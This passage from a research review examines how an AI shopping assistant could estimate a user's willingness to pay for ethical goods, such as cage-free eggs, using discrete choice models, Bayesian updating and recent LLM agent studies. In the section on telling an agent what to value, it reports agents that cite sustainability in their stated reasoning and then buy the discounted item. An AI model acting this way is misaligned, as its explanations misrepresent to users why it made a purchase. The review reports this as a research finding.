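The judges are also a weak standard. They answered "I do not know" in 27% of their 1,047 comparisons, and they agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons that both answered. Their kappa was 0.247, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the judges had read the written reasons, they may have favored whichever value a participant mentioned. Counting how often a participant mentioned each value matched the judges about as well as the combined method did, so adding the choices barely helped.

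Nobody asked the participants whether the rankings were right, though Liscio and colleagues say this would be the most effective check. But participants may not know why they chose as they did. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) recounts a 1977 argument by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson that people have limited access to the causes of their judgments, so they give explanations that seem plausible. For example, an egg buyer who picks a carton for its picture of a meadow may sincerely say they picked it for the hens' welfare.

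Liscio and colleagues also tested a strategy for choosing whom an assistant should question first. It started with the people whose choices implied a ranking of values most different from the one their reasons implied, and checked whether a language model had interpreted those reasons correctly. In a simulation that used existing labels in place of participants' answers, the strategy did no better than picking people at random.

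One likely cause is a poor measure of inconsistency. People who wrote little mentioned few values, so the ranking based on their reasons was mostly ties. That made it look very different from the ranking based on their choices, even if the person saw no conflict. An assistant could make the same mistake by inferring a conflict when a user has bought eggs a hundred times and mentioned hens once.

### Broad priorities and specific requests

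Some kinds of statement are more useful than others. Chen and colleagues analyzed a dataset in which 1,396 people said how important seven qualities of an AI's answers, such as factuality and safety, were to them. The same people then scored 29,347 answers from 21 models from 1 to 100.

People who said a quality mattered more to them gave relatively higher scores to models that other participants had perceived as strong on that quality. But they did not reliably give higher scores to answers with more of the countable text features meant to measure it.

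If the same is true of food, a user who says they care about animal welfare may choose eggs that seem humane, even caged eggs with a meadow on the carton. An assistant that judged eggs by their certifications would then predict the user's purchases badly. But it might serve the user better, since someone who cares about hens presumably wants them to actually live well.

Specific requests were more informative. Length was the measured feature most strongly linked to scores, although the survey never asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored about 5.6 points higher. But people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. By analogy, "only cage-free" should predict a user's choices better than "I care about animals," though nobody in the study was paying to act on a principle.

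Knowing about the individual added little. The most useful personal information improved predictions of which answer someone would prefer by 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points for a better model of what people like in general. People differed in stable ways, but a typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate those differences well. An assistant with a year of someone's grocery orders has more information, unless the orders are all the same.

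### Does the model learn the value or the packaging?

Suppose the egg buyer has chosen cage-free eggs in brown cardboard cartons over caged eggs in clear plastic twenty times. Then the store changes suppliers, and the cage-free eggs come in clear plastic and the caged eggs in brown cardboard. An assistant that has learned to buy cage-free eggs will still buy them, while one that has learned to buy brown cartons will buy the caged eggs.

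*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models this way. Each model received 5, 20 or 40 examples of a user choosing between two AI tools. The user always preferred the tool with one moral value and one superficial feature, such as fairness and a formal style, over the tool with a different value and the opposite style. The model then had to predict which tool the user would choose when the styles were swapped, so that the preferred value came with the other style.

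The models predicted the choice that matched the value only 30% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. More examples didn't help, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to generalize from the underlying value raised the rate to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%. The rate also varied by value, at 42% for universalism (concern for the welfare of all people and nature) and 51% for tradition.

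These numbers show which way the models lean, but not that the models were wrong. In the examples, the value and the style always appeared together, so either could explain every choice, and some real users choose an AI tool for its style. The choices alone can't determine which explanation is right, as with the contrived explanations of the egg buyer's purchases. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that the value isn't always the reasonable prediction, and that always pairing the two made their test a worst case.

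Still, if a model assumes by default that people choose for superficial reasons, it will tend to underestimate their ethics. The models did well at a related task when the researchers told them which values were involved, so the difficulty seems to be working out which value is behind the choices. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

The benchmark gives assistants a reason to combine a user's words with their purchases. One sentence from the user, such as "I buy these because the hens aren't in cages," would reveal the reason for buying that twenty purchases left unclear, provided the user knows their own motive.

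### Guessing motives from a screen

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries to infer a person's motives from screenshots of several days of computer use, without asking for an explanation. A language model first turns the screenshots into plain observations, such as "she asked for a rewrite, then rejected it as pretentious." It then looks for patterns and contradictions among each day's observations and proposes motives that would explain them. One observation can support several motives. Finally, the model compares the motives from different days to see which ones recur.

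Nine people rated statements about themselves from −3 to 3, both for accuracy and for whether the statement revealed something important about who they were. Some statements came from this method and others from an earlier one that mostly reports facts and habits. This method averaged 1.17 for importance and 1.30 for accuracy, while the earlier one averaged −0.37 and 1.72. The difference in accuracy isn't statistically significant (p = 0.08), but 174 ratings from nine people are too few to rule out a real loss of accuracy.

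The researchers then built an agent, Dawn, that used these inferred motives to suggest ways it could help. Twelve other people rated its suggestions and those of an agent given only information about the task. Dawn's suggestions were rated higher for addressing underlying needs, averaging 4.60 out of 7 compared with 3.84. Both agents' suggestions scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

Unlike the Dutch study, this one let participants judge their own results. But people can find a statement about their character convincing because it is flattering or would fit almost anyone. One participant said a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion, which shows that the statement was persuasive but not that it was true. The researchers could test for this by also showing participants statements written about others in the study.

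Some of the errors involved the kind of judgment an assistant would have to make about eggs. The software detected that one participant cooked with friends and also had research to do, and inferred that the cooking was a problem. He agreed that the two competed for his time, but not that this was bad. Given the egg buyer's remark and the $3 cartons, software might similarly infer that the buyer was failing to live up to their values, even though the buyer had weighed the cost and was content with the decision. Another participant's results were inaccurate because the software had data on her only from spring break.

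### Telling an agent what to value

An assistant that knows its user's values still has to choose purchases that fit them. Gebreegziabher, Yoo and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *The Behavioral Fabric of LLM-Powered GUI Agents*. They built copies of six kinds of website, including one modeled on Amazon, and gave four AI agents 14 tasks, such as buying milk or booking a flight. In the instructions, they told the agents that the customer, Sarah, had one of six broad values, such as universalism or frugality, or one of six narrower preferences, such as vegan products. In some runs, they left out her values. The agents completed 427 runs.

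The values influenced what the agents bought. Agents with universalism as a value, for example, tended to choose organic products. That is a reasonable guess, but "organic" is only a rough proxy for the welfare of people and nature, as is a brand's durability, which some agents used. An assistant that knew only that the egg buyer held this value might buy organic eggs when the buyer mainly cared whether the hens were caged.

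Discounts often kept agents from following the user's values. On the six tasks with badges for deals, bestsellers or popular items, an agent running on GPT-4o took an average of 2.6 steps to act on one of the broad values, compared with 5.9 on tasks without badges. Some of that difference could come from the tasks themselves, but it remained after the researchers adjusted for task type. Agents sometimes wrote about sustainability in their reasoning and then bought the item with the bigger discount. Even agents told that Sarah was frugal picked the first pair of headphones with a discount badge when comparable pairs without one cost less.

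The researchers call this a "reasoning-action gap." It resembles the value-action gap in people, but the agents had no financial pressures or habits that could explain it. A user who reads an agent's explanation may therefore think the agent acted on their values when it mostly responded to a red label.

When the researchers told the agents nothing about Sarah's values, the agents favored cheap and highly rated items. Every milk they bought was among the cheapest 40% available, and the headphones they bought were on average cheaper than about 90% of the alternatives. *PriceBench* (2026) studies such defaults more systematically, estimating 28 models' price sensitivity from the bookings they make. An agent with similar defaults might start by buying the $3 carton for the egg buyer before it had learned anything about them, and its early purchases would then be evidence of the model's defaults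 rather than the user's values.

The experiment gave each agent only one value or preference at a time, with no purchase history to contradict it. It therefore shows how agents act on a single value, but not how they would weigh conflicting ones, such as the egg buyer's universalism and frugality. The researchers themselves also judged whether each purchase fit the value, although two people who both care about nature might disagree about which milk to buy.

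### When users don't know what they want yet

All these methods assume that the user already has a preference to find. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that shoppers often don't, because they don't know enough about the product. It divides product features into three kinds, using terms from economics. Shoppers can state a preference about a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they have a preference about an experience feature, such as a slogan on a shirt. They need an explanation before they have a preference about a credence feature. The difference between "cage-free" and "free-range" eggs is probably a credence feature for many people.

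The researchers built a benchmark called CoShop, with 300 simulated shoppers based on real customers' records for clothes, movies and books. An agent has up to five turns to talk to a shopper, then searches the catalog and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, using only the preferences they have formed by then. The agent succeeds if the shopper picks the last item the real customer bought or rated highly.

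Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it knew all the shopper's preferences at the start, but only 27.6% when it had to help the shopper form them. On that second task, the best result for any of the five models in any category was GPT-5.2's 56% on clothes. The models asked many questions and showed examples but didn't volunteer explanations, so no shopper ever formed a preference about a credence feature, such as "vegan" or "sustainable" for clothes.

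That last result partly reflects how the researchers classified the features. They counted a feature as credence if it was rare in the catalog or if the customer bought it less often than its share of the catalog would suggest. Under that rule, sustainability would count as credence for a customer who understands sustainable clothing but doesn't want to pay for it. In a separate study, 25 people answered questions about sweaters, and those who asked for an explanation could state a preference afterward in 75% of cases. This suggests that explanations help, although the study didn't test an ethical purchase.

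The researchers also gave two models the simulated shoppers' past ratings or purchases, expecting this to help. They report minimal gains, but in their results both models did worse in all three categories. GPT-4.1-mini's average success rate fell from 36% to 24%. It rose to 46% when the researchers instead replaced the agents' descriptions of products with complete ones.

Like Ellis and Huang's experiment, CoShop treats what a person chose as the right answer. If an agent explained how a fabric was made and the shopper switched to a more sustainable jacket, the agent would fail whenever the real customer had bought the less sustainable one. A high score would therefore show that an agent can lead people to what they would have bought anyway, which is a poor measure of how well it serves someone whose purchases conflict with their ethics.

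*AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, tests agents on simulated users who leave out details, want things the store doesn't have, or will accept a substitute. None of these is a conflict between what a user professes and what they buy. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes that kind of conflict in a student who keeps asking for direct answers while trying to learn a subject. It also notes that researchers lack real-world benchmarks for how well a system adapts to a person over time.

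A user's judgments of specific cases are another source of evidence. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people to imagine being a particular shopper and say whether an agent should buy an item, ask first or leave it alone. A simple program given 30 to 40 of one person's answers predicted that person's other answers with a median accuracy of 79%, better than any of the ready-made models and prompts the researchers tried. These answers are stated preferences, but they concern a particular product at a particular price, so they are closer to "Should I buy the $5 carton this week?" than to an opinion about farming.

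What the program learned didn't carry over from clothes to hotel bookings. An assistant might therefore need to ask a user about food separately, even if it had already learned their views on other purchases well.

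## How can a person's rate of tradeoff between ethics and money be estimated?

If a user agrees to the $5 carton this week, *W*, their willingness to pay for uncaged hens, is probably at least $2, but it could be $2.10 or $6. To estimate *W*, researchers collect choices at different prices and find the tradeoff rate that best fits them.

In 1931, the psychologist Leon Thurstone asked people to compare bundles of goods. For example, if they had six hats instead of eight, how many pairs of shoes would they need to be just as satisfied as with eight hats and eight pairs of shoes? *Foundations of Stated Preference Elicitation* (Ben-Akiva, McFadden and Train, 2019) recounts that Harold Hotelling and Ragnar Frisch objected that the exact point of indifference is hard to pin down, and doubted that such answers could predict what people buy. Since the 1980s, market researchers have mostly used discrete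 choice experiments, in which people only have to say which product they would choose from each of a series of menus.

### What a choice experiment varies

Ben-Akiva and colleagues give the example of paper towels that differ in price, number of sheets, absorbency, strength when wet and brand. An experiment on eggs might include these menus:

| Menu | Carton A | Carton B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caged, brown, $3.00 | Cage-free, white, $3.50 |
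| 2 | Caged, white, $3.00 | Cage-free, brown, $5.00 |
| 3 | Caged, white, $4.00 | Cage-free, white, $4.00 |
| 4 | Caged, brown, $3.00 | Caged, white, $3.50 |

In a store, the cage-free eggs may always be the brown ones, so a preference for brown shells could be mistaken for concern about hens. In an experiment, the researcher varies shell color and cage-free status separately to distinguish the two. The researcher also sets the prices, so the experiment can show how people would respond to a premium that no store near them charges.

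The researcher then fits the noisy-choice model. If the cartons are otherwise the same, the chance of choosing cage-free eggs depends on *bW* − *bd*, where *b* is how consistently people choose what they prefer, *W* is their willingness to pay for cage-free eggs, and *d* is the premium in dollars. Statistical software uses the choices to estimate the cage-free coefficient, *bW*, and the price coefficient, −*b*. Dividing the first by the second, ignoring the minus sign, cancels *b* and gives *W*. Bierlaire's *Note on the scale parameter* explains that the coefficients mean little on their own because researchers can infer only the product of a preference and the consistency with which people act on it. If everyone became half as consistent, both coefficients would halve and their ratio would stay the same. Haghani and colleagues therefore point out that comparing willingness to pay across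 data sets avoids a problem with comparing coefficients.

Lusk (2018) used a survey of egg choices to project market shares. At equal prices, 64% of people would choose cage-free eggs, compared with 45% at a premium of 50 cents and 33% at a premium of $1, so about half would choose them at a premium somewhat below 50 cents. But if the cage-free eggs are also brown, and the ordinary eggs are white and carry "natural" and omega-3 labels, only 41% would choose cage-free even at equal prices. This lower share doesn't necessarily mean that people care less about hens, because market share depends on all of the eggs' features, so the researcher needs to estimate a separate coefficient for each one.

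### When purchases and surveys give different rates

Suppose a store has purchase records and survey answers from a large group of shoppers choosing between the same two kinds of carton. We treat the shoppers as alike to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | Purchases | Survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free coefficient | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Price coefficient, per dollar | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Tradeoff rate (*W*) | $0.50 | $1.50 |
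| Choose cage-free at a $1 premium | 27% | 65% |

The last row comes from the noisy-choice formula. For purchases, 1.0 − 2.0 is −1.0, and 1/(1 + exp(1.0)) is 27%. For the survey, 1.8 − 1.2 is 0.6, which gives 65%.

Careless survey answers alone can't explain this gap, because extra randomness moves every probability toward 50% but never past it. If respondents had the same preferences as buyers but answered less consistently, with both purchase coefficients multiplied by 0.6, 35% would say they would buy the cage-free eggs.

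In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere turned this reasoning into a test. If two data sets differ only in randomness, each coefficient in one should be the same multiple of its counterpart in the other. Here the multiples are 1.8 for cages and 0.6 for price. Because chance can also make the multiples differ, the researcher fits both data sets with one shared set of coefficients and a scale factor for the difference in randomness, then checks whether this fits much worse than separate coefficients for each data set. With enough data, the test would show that these shoppers' two data sets differ in more than randomness.

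Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa had already proposed a model that can handle such a failure. Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada, in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*, add a term that appears only in the survey half of the model. Let *F* be 1 for cage-free eggs and 0 for caged eggs, and let *P* be the price in dollars. The utilities for the egg example are then:

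- in purchases, 1.0*F* − 2.0*P*
- in the survey, 0.6 × (1.0*F* − 2.0*P* + 2.0*F*)

The scale factor is 0.6 and the survey shift is 2.0. Multiplying out the second line gives 1.8*F* − 1.2*P*, which matches the survey. Since a dollar is worth 2.0 units of utility, the shift is worth $1, which is the difference between the two tradeoff rates. In practice, software estimates all four numbers at once by finding the values that make the purchases and answers together most probable.

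The perfect fit is not evidence for the model, because four adjustable numbers can always match four coefficients. A store that also varied shell color and organic labels could test whether the coefficients for those two attributes differ between the two data sets by the same factor of 0.6.

The split between scale and shift also depends on assuming that a dollar matters as much in a survey as at the checkout. If instead hens matter equally in both settings but people treat each imaginary dollar as a third of a real one, a scale factor of 1.8 reproduces the same coefficients. Survey answers would then be more consistent than purchases rather than less. This is quite plausible because Haghani and colleagues say hypothetical choices typically contain the least measurement error and everyday choices the most.

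### What the joint model was built for

Morikawa and colleagues were trying to forecast train travel in a Japanese corridor, where the operator wanted to replace regular train cars with more comfortable ones. Four of the 26 daily trains already had them. These trains cost no extra and were always full, so the researchers couldn't tell from ticket sales how many more people would have taken one. They asked people traveling by bus or car how they would travel if there were 13 such trains a day.

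The researchers estimated from people's actual trips that business travelers valued an hour saved on board at about 1,500 yen. The estimate was 400 yen from the survey and 560 yen from the joint model. The coefficient for time was not clearly different from zero in any of the three models, so the joint estimate is less reliable than it looks. The survey was more useful for estimating the effect of the new trains, which was clearly positive. The joint model predicted that they would raise rail's share of trips from 73.5% to 77.4%.

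The model reproduced the shares for existing services perfectly, but Morikawa and colleagues explain that it had to, because its constants were estimated from actual trips. Checking whether rail's share rose as predicted after the trains changed would be a better test.

The same method can combine more than two sources. *Alternative non-market value-elicitation methods* pools one sample of actual purchases with six samples that answered different kinds of hypothetical question about the same good, and lets the amount of randomness differ between samples. An assistant could treat corrections, instructions and answers to its questions as separate sources, but it would also have to account for the fact that they all come from one person. Hensher, Rose and Greene criticize a popular shortcut for joint estimation in *Combining RP and SP data* because it treats a person's repeated answers as independent.

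### Exaggeration or unexpressed concern?

Morikawa and colleagues forecast with the purchase half of the model and drop survey biases, because "our concern is actual behavior, not experimental response." For the eggs, this gives a *W* of $0.50 and a forecast that 27% will buy at a $1 premium. Using the purchase half is the right choice for a store deciding how many cartons to stock.

Attributing the distortion to the survey answers is a questionable choice for an assistant trying to learn what its user values. The survey shift is only the difference between a person's survey answers and their purchases, and the model fits equally well if the purchases are treated as the distorted set.

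| Interpretation | Weight on cage-free | Distortion | *W* |
|---|---|---|---|
| People exaggerate in surveys | 1.0 | Survey adds 2.0 | $0.50 |
| Some of each | 2.0 | Survey adds 1.0, shopping removes 1.0 | $1.00 |
| Purchases fail to express real concern | 3.0 | Shopping removes 2.0 | $1.50 |

All three rows predict that 27% will buy and 65% will say they would. More data of the same kind would make the estimate of the shift more precise but would not show which row is right. Calling the shift "survey bias" is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann showed cannot be learned from behavior alone.

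If habit or a misleading carton causes the distortion, removing that cause should change what people buy. In the last row, 73% of shoppers would buy cage-free eggs at a $1 premium once all such obstacles were removed, while in the first row the share would stay at 27%. A researcher could also ask follow-up questions about how certain people are, to see how much of the shift comes from unsure answers. The most direct evidence would be the choices people endorse.

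### Estimating one person's rate

Unlike a store, which can average over thousands of shoppers, an assistant may have only a few informative choices from one user, so it also has to use what it knows about other people. A hierarchical Bayesian model assumes that each person's *W* comes from a distribution across the population, and software estimates that distribution and each person's *W* together. If the assistant has seen only a few of a person's choices, its estimate for them is close to the population average, and it moves away from that average as evidence accumulates.

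Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, use a closely related method. They estimate the population distribution first, then apply Bayes' rule to each person. The probability that someone has a particular set of tastes, given their choices, is proportional to

how common those tastes are × how likely those tastes make the person's choices.

They first tried this on simulated customers whose tastes they knew, with a standard deviation of 1 across the population. Guessing the average for everyone gave a typical error of 0.8. The error fell to about 0.72 after one choice, 0.45 after ten, 0.35 after twenty and 0.25 after fifty. But each simulated choice offered new options, so an assistant would learn far less from fifty weeks of choices between the same two cartons at the same prices.

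Revelt and Train then used a survey in which 361 customers each chose among four electricity suppliers 8 to 12 times. The average customer would pay about a fifth to a quarter of a cent more per kilowatt-hour to shorten the contract by a year, while the first customer in the data wanted a longer one. The model gave the supplier each customer chose in the last question an average probability of 35% without using their earlier answers and 50% with them. Using those answers improved predictions for 260 customers and worsened them for the other 101. This is good evidence that a handful of choices can distinguish one person from another, but weaker evidence about real shopping, because all the answers were hypothetical.

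The researchers also gave every customer the same price coefficient, because a coefficient near zero produces an absurdly high willingness to pay. As a result, someone who hardly notices prices can look like someone who cares a lot about everything else. Letting the coefficient vary may not fully solve this. Davis, Burton and Kragt cite a warning that even models with different terms for people's preferences and the randomness in their choices may not separate the two.

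### One update, and the next question

Suppose that among shoppers similar to the egg buyer, half have a *W* of $0, 30% have $1 and 20% have $3. Also suppose they all choose with a *b* of 2, as in the purchase data above. The user then buys caged eggs when the premium is $2.

| *W* | Before the purchase | Chance of buying caged eggs | After the purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 50% | 98% | 63% |
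| $1 | 30% | 88% | 34% |
| $3 | 20% | 12% | 3% |

Each entry in the last column is the product of the two entries before it, divided by the sum of those products, which is 78%. The average estimate of *W* falls from 90 cents to 43 cents.

The remark about cages contains no price, but we can include it in the calculation in the same way. Suppose 10% of people with a *W* of $0 would make such a remark, compared with 30% of those at $1 and 60% of those at $3. The probabilities become 34%, 56% and 10%, and the average rises to 86 cents, close to its starting value. The result depends heavily on those invented percentages. To replace them with real estimates, researchers would need to link what people say in conversation to what they buy.

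The assistant can also calculate which question to ask next. Drake, Payró and colleagues, in *Bayesian Adaptive Choice Experiments*, choose each menu by mutual information, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty on average. Researchers measure it in bits, and learning the result of a fair coin toss is worth one bit. Assuming the user answers as consistently as they buy, the values for three possible questions are:

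| Premium in the question | Knowing only the purchase | Knowing the purchase and the remark |
|---|---|---|
| 75 cents | 0.18 bits | 0.22 bits |
| $2 | 0.12 bits | 0.25 bits |
| $4 | 0.02 bits | 0.03 bits |

Almost everyone would refuse to pay a $4 premium, so asking about it is nearly useless. If the assistant knows only about the purchase, it would learn the most by asking about a premium of about 75 cents. Once it also knows about the remark, asking about a premium of about $2 is slightly better.

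The most informative question isn't always the most useful for deciding what to buy. If the assistant knows only about the purchase, asking whether the person would pay 75 cents extra wouldn't change which eggs it should buy at a $2 premium, whatever the answer. If it also knows about the remark, a yes to paying $2 extra would raise the average estimate of *W* to $2.06, just enough to justify the better carton.

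Toubia, Hauser and Garcia (2007) tested methods for choosing each person's next question. Allowing for prior knowledge and for errors in people's answers improved the methods in simulations, and a field experiment with over 2,200 wine consumers gave promising results. *Adaptive Preference Measurement with Unstructured Data* extends the idea to products that sellers describe with photos and text. This could suit egg cartons, where a picture of a meadow may matter more to buyers than the words "cage-free."

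### Features that move together and prices that don't

An assistant working from grocery orders can't design menus like these. Chang, Lusk and Norwood (2010), in *The Price of Happy Hens*, found that cage-free eggs cost an average of 57% more than conventional ones in US stores, and that about 42% of the typical premium came from the color of the eggs, not how the hens lived. If the same share applied to the $2 premium on the user's eggs, 84 cents would be for color, and a user who likes brown eggs might pay the premium with a *W* of only $1.16. The USDA has similarly separated the premiums for overlapping label claims by matching store sales from 2008 to 2018 with data on package labels. Both studies estimate what the market charges for each feature, not what any one shopper would pay for it.

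A premium that hardly varies causes a different problem. The price coefficient is then imprecise, and dividing by it can give very different values of *W*. Suppose the cage-free coefficient is 1.0 and the price coefficient is 2.0 with a standard error of 0.9. The 95% confidence interval for the price coefficient runs from about 0.24 to 3.76, so *W* could be anywhere from 27 cents to over $4. Some researchers rewrite the model to estimate *W* directly, which avoids the unstable division but can't make up for the lack of price variation.

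Asking about a wider range of prices can change the answer. *Mitigating cost vector effects in stated choice experiments using cheap talk* (2024) reports an experiment on coastal management in Germany in which people shown higher costs appeared willing to pay significantly more for the same outcomes. A script about hypothetical bias and repeated reminders that people could decline together reduced this effect substantially. Without these measures, an assistant that asked about premiums of $1 to $6 might find a higher *W* than one that asked about 10 cents to $1.

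### People who refuse to trade

Some people say they wouldn't trade a particular value for any amount of money. Psychologists call such values "protected" or "sacred." If the egg buyer held one and refused caged eggs at every premium from 10 cents to $6, the data would show only that *W* is above about $6. A standard model would still estimate *W*, but the estimate would mostly reflect the highest premium in the experiment.

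In *Do we say what we do?*, Smeele, van Cranenburgh and colleagues (2026) asked Dutch adults to choose between organ transplant policies with different numbers of deaths, qualities of life for patients and increases in health insurance premiums. Their model adds a penalty for taboo trades, where an option saves money but does worse on deaths or quality of life than the alternative. People would pay €3.72 a month to prevent 100 deaths and €21.09 to improve patients' quality of life from moderate to good. On average, they would pay almost nothing extra to avoid making a taboo trade.

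The average hides a difference between religious people, who would pay €3.79 a month to avoid such a trade, and nonreligious people, whose figure was −€2.90. The two groups were much closer after reading a cheap-talk script. Smeele and colleagues attribute this to religious people thinking more about cost, and say the script had little effect on others. But their estimates imply that the figure for nonreligious people rose by more than €4, about as much as the figure for religious people fell.

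With eggs, this kind of penalty would make a user more likely to choose the cage-free carton when it costs slightly more. Suppose a user has a *W* of 50 cents and would also pay $1 to avoid trading hens' welfare for money. When both cartons cost the same, caged eggs save nothing, so there is no penalty. With a *b* of 2, the user picks the cage-free carton 73% of the time. When cage-free eggs cost 10 cents more, choosing the caged ones becomes a taboo trade, and the share rises to 94%. An assistant could look for this jump. But a large enough saving would outweigh the $1 penalty, so the model doesn't describe someone who would never trade at all.

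People with absolute values may be rarer than surveys suggest. In 2000, Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found that many people who claimed an absolute value made exceptions when they thought of counterexamples, or when the harm was small or unlikely enough. Making exceptions doesn't mean the value is insincere, and an assistant would still be wrong to record "never buy caged eggs" as a *W* of $6, because it might then buy them when cage-free eggs cost $7 more.

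### Buying better eggs and giving them up

A person can also have two rates for the same eggs. The least money a person would take to give something up (willingness to accept) is usually higher than the most they would pay to get it (willingness to pay). In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave mugs to about a third of a group of students. The typical owner wanted about $7 to sell, while the typical buyer offered about $3. In 2002, John Horowitz and Kenneth McConnell reviewed 45 studies and found that willingness to accept was about seven times willingness to pay on average, with larger ratios for goods that people don't ordinarily buy and sell.

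Economists disagree about why people often demand more money to give up a good than they would pay to get it. Many think the reason is that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. But Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler found in 2005 that this gap disappeared for mugs when they trained people in how the procedure worked and kept their decisions anonymous. Michael Hanemann showed in 1991 that standard theory allows a large gap when a good has no close substitute. Keeping hens out of cages might be such a good for someone who thinks no amount of cheaper coffee would make up for caging them.

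Suppose the egg buyer would pay $1.20 more to switch to cage-free eggs but, once used to them, would need to save $2.50 to switch back. At a $2 premium, this user keeps buying whichever kind they already buy. An assistant that saw the user buying caged eggs would conclude that *W* is below $2, while one that saw the user buying cage-free eggs would conclude that it is above $2. Both conclusions would be correct for their starting points, and more purchases from the same starting point wouldn't reveal that *W* depends on it.

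### How noise can look like inconsistency

People also seem to contradict themselves when they choose between two options and then name a value for each. In experiments with gambles, they tend to pick the safer option more often than their own valuations imply. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows that random error can produce this pattern in people whose preferences never change, though some researchers have concluded from it that people have no stable preferences to measure.

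Suppose the egg buyer has a steady *W* of $1.50. An assistant sometimes asks them to choose between the cartons and sometimes asks for the most they would pay. Random error typically shifts their choices by $2 and their stated amounts by 50 cents. Both errors follow a bell curve centered on zero.

| Premium | Chooses cage-free | Names an amount above the premium |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 60% | 84% |
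| $2 | 40% | 16% |

At a $2 premium, the user seems to care more about hens when choosing than when naming a price, but at $1 the user seems to care less when choosing. Both patterns arise because choices are noisier here, which brings their percentages closer to 50%, and neither reflects a change in *W*.

O'Donoghue and colleagues therefore test whether the two percentages fall on the same side of 50%, as they do in both rows. The test assumes that errors are symmetric and unrelated to people's preferences, and that preferences are symmetric across the population. They could reject stable preferences in only 20% of 323 earlier experiments and 12% of 424 more recent ones. The 27% and 65% in the store example would fail this test in a large enough sample. But if the randomness in people's choices can vary with their values, even that gap is compatible with stable preferences.

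This test is weak, so its failure to reject stability doesn't show that preferences are stable. When the researchers used data linking each person's choices to the same person's valuations, and assumed that preferences and errors follow bell curves, they rejected stable average preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choices implied more caution than valuations in about half of the groups and less in the other half. The bell-curve assumption may partly explain the rejections, since the valuations weren't symmetrically distributed.

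Although these experiments used lotteries, where nobody has an ethical image to protect, they still give an assistant a reason not to treat one mismatch as hypocrisy. A user who names $1 as their limit and then buys the $5 carton may have made two noisy reports of the same *W*. O'Donoghue and colleagues recommend collecting both choices and valuations from each person, which would help an assistant estimate how noisy each measure is.

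### Reporting a range

An assistant could estimate a user's tradeoff rate in these steps:

1. Define the good and the unit, such as one carton of cage-free eggs for this household, with the other features held as constant as possible.
2. Start from the purchases of similar shoppers. Update on the user's own orders, but count a run of automatic reorders as roughly one decision.
3. Ask about a premium at which the answer would be informative and could change the order. Tell the user that the assistant will act on the answer.
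4. Fit the purchases and answers together. Calculate *W* once with the survey shift as exaggeration and once with it as real concern, and widen the range to allow for statistical error.
5. If the user has switched cartons before, estimate what they would pay to switch and what they would need to save to switch back. Keep both figures.
6. Record a refusal to trade as a rule, in the user's own words, without converting it into a price.
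7. Ask about laws and other collective rules separately, and store the answers separately.

With the figures from the store example, step 4 gives a range of $0.50 to $1.50 before statistical error. Anywhere in that range, the cage-free eggs are worth buying at a premium of 30 cents but not at $2. At $1, the answer depends on what the shift means, and a single estimate would hide that question, which is the one the user most needs to settle.

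Step 7 matters because a ban changes the eggs everyone buys, while the user pays extra only for their own. Woolley estimates that California's ban was worth $20 a year to the median voter, who buys roughly 24 dozen eggs a year. If an assistant divided the first figure by the second, it would get a *W* of about 85 cents a dozen, nearly eight times the 11 cents that the median shopper would pay.

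## What should an assistant do when words and actions conflict?

Suppose an assistant has inferred that the egg buyer's willingness to pay, *W*, is probably between $0.50 and $1.50. If cage-free eggs cost $1 more, that range is compatible with buying either carton, but the assistant still has to choose one. It could follow any of five policies.

| Policy | Eggs in the basket | If the assistant is wrong | Who bears the cost |
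|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the stated value | Cage-free | The user pays for something they wouldn't have chosen | The user, at up to $104 a year for a $2 premium |
| Follow past behavior | Caged | The user keeps funding cages they would have paid to avoid | The hens, and the user if they find out |
| Blend the two | Cage-free only when the premium is low, or only in some weeks | The user gets a compromise they may never have wanted | The user and the hens, a little each |
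| Ask | Whichever the user picks | The user gives a hasty or polite answer | The user, in time and perhaps in money |
| Offer a default the user can see and change | Usually the one the assistant preselected | A user who notices swaps the carton | Mostly users who don't notice, and the hens |

Some of these mistakes are easier to notice than others. A user who gets $5 eggs sees a higher price and may complain, while one who gets the usual $3 carton sees nothing new. A developer that judged the policies by counting complaints would therefore tend to favor copying past behavior, even if many users would have preferred to switch.

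Blending can mean two things. The assistant can treat the remark about cages and the purchases as evidence about a single *W*, settle on $1, and buy cage-free eggs whenever they cost less than $1 extra, which is sensible if the two signals measure the same thing. The assistant can also alternate between the cartons, which costs an extra $52 a year at a $2 premium. Alternating halves the loss from a wrong guess but guarantees that half the cartons are wrong, so on average it can't beat the better of the two fixed choices. It would also make no sense to a user who objects to supporting cages at all.

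### The case for acting on what the user says

Users have authority over their own aims, and their purchase history partly reflects how well they have pursued those aims. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that preferences inferred from behavior mix a person's values with impulse, social pressure and addiction. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships looks the same in the data whether the reason is ambition or pressure from others. Bernheim and Rangel's rule for discarding choices made under bad conditions doesn't solve this, because deciding which conditions are bad requires a value judgment.

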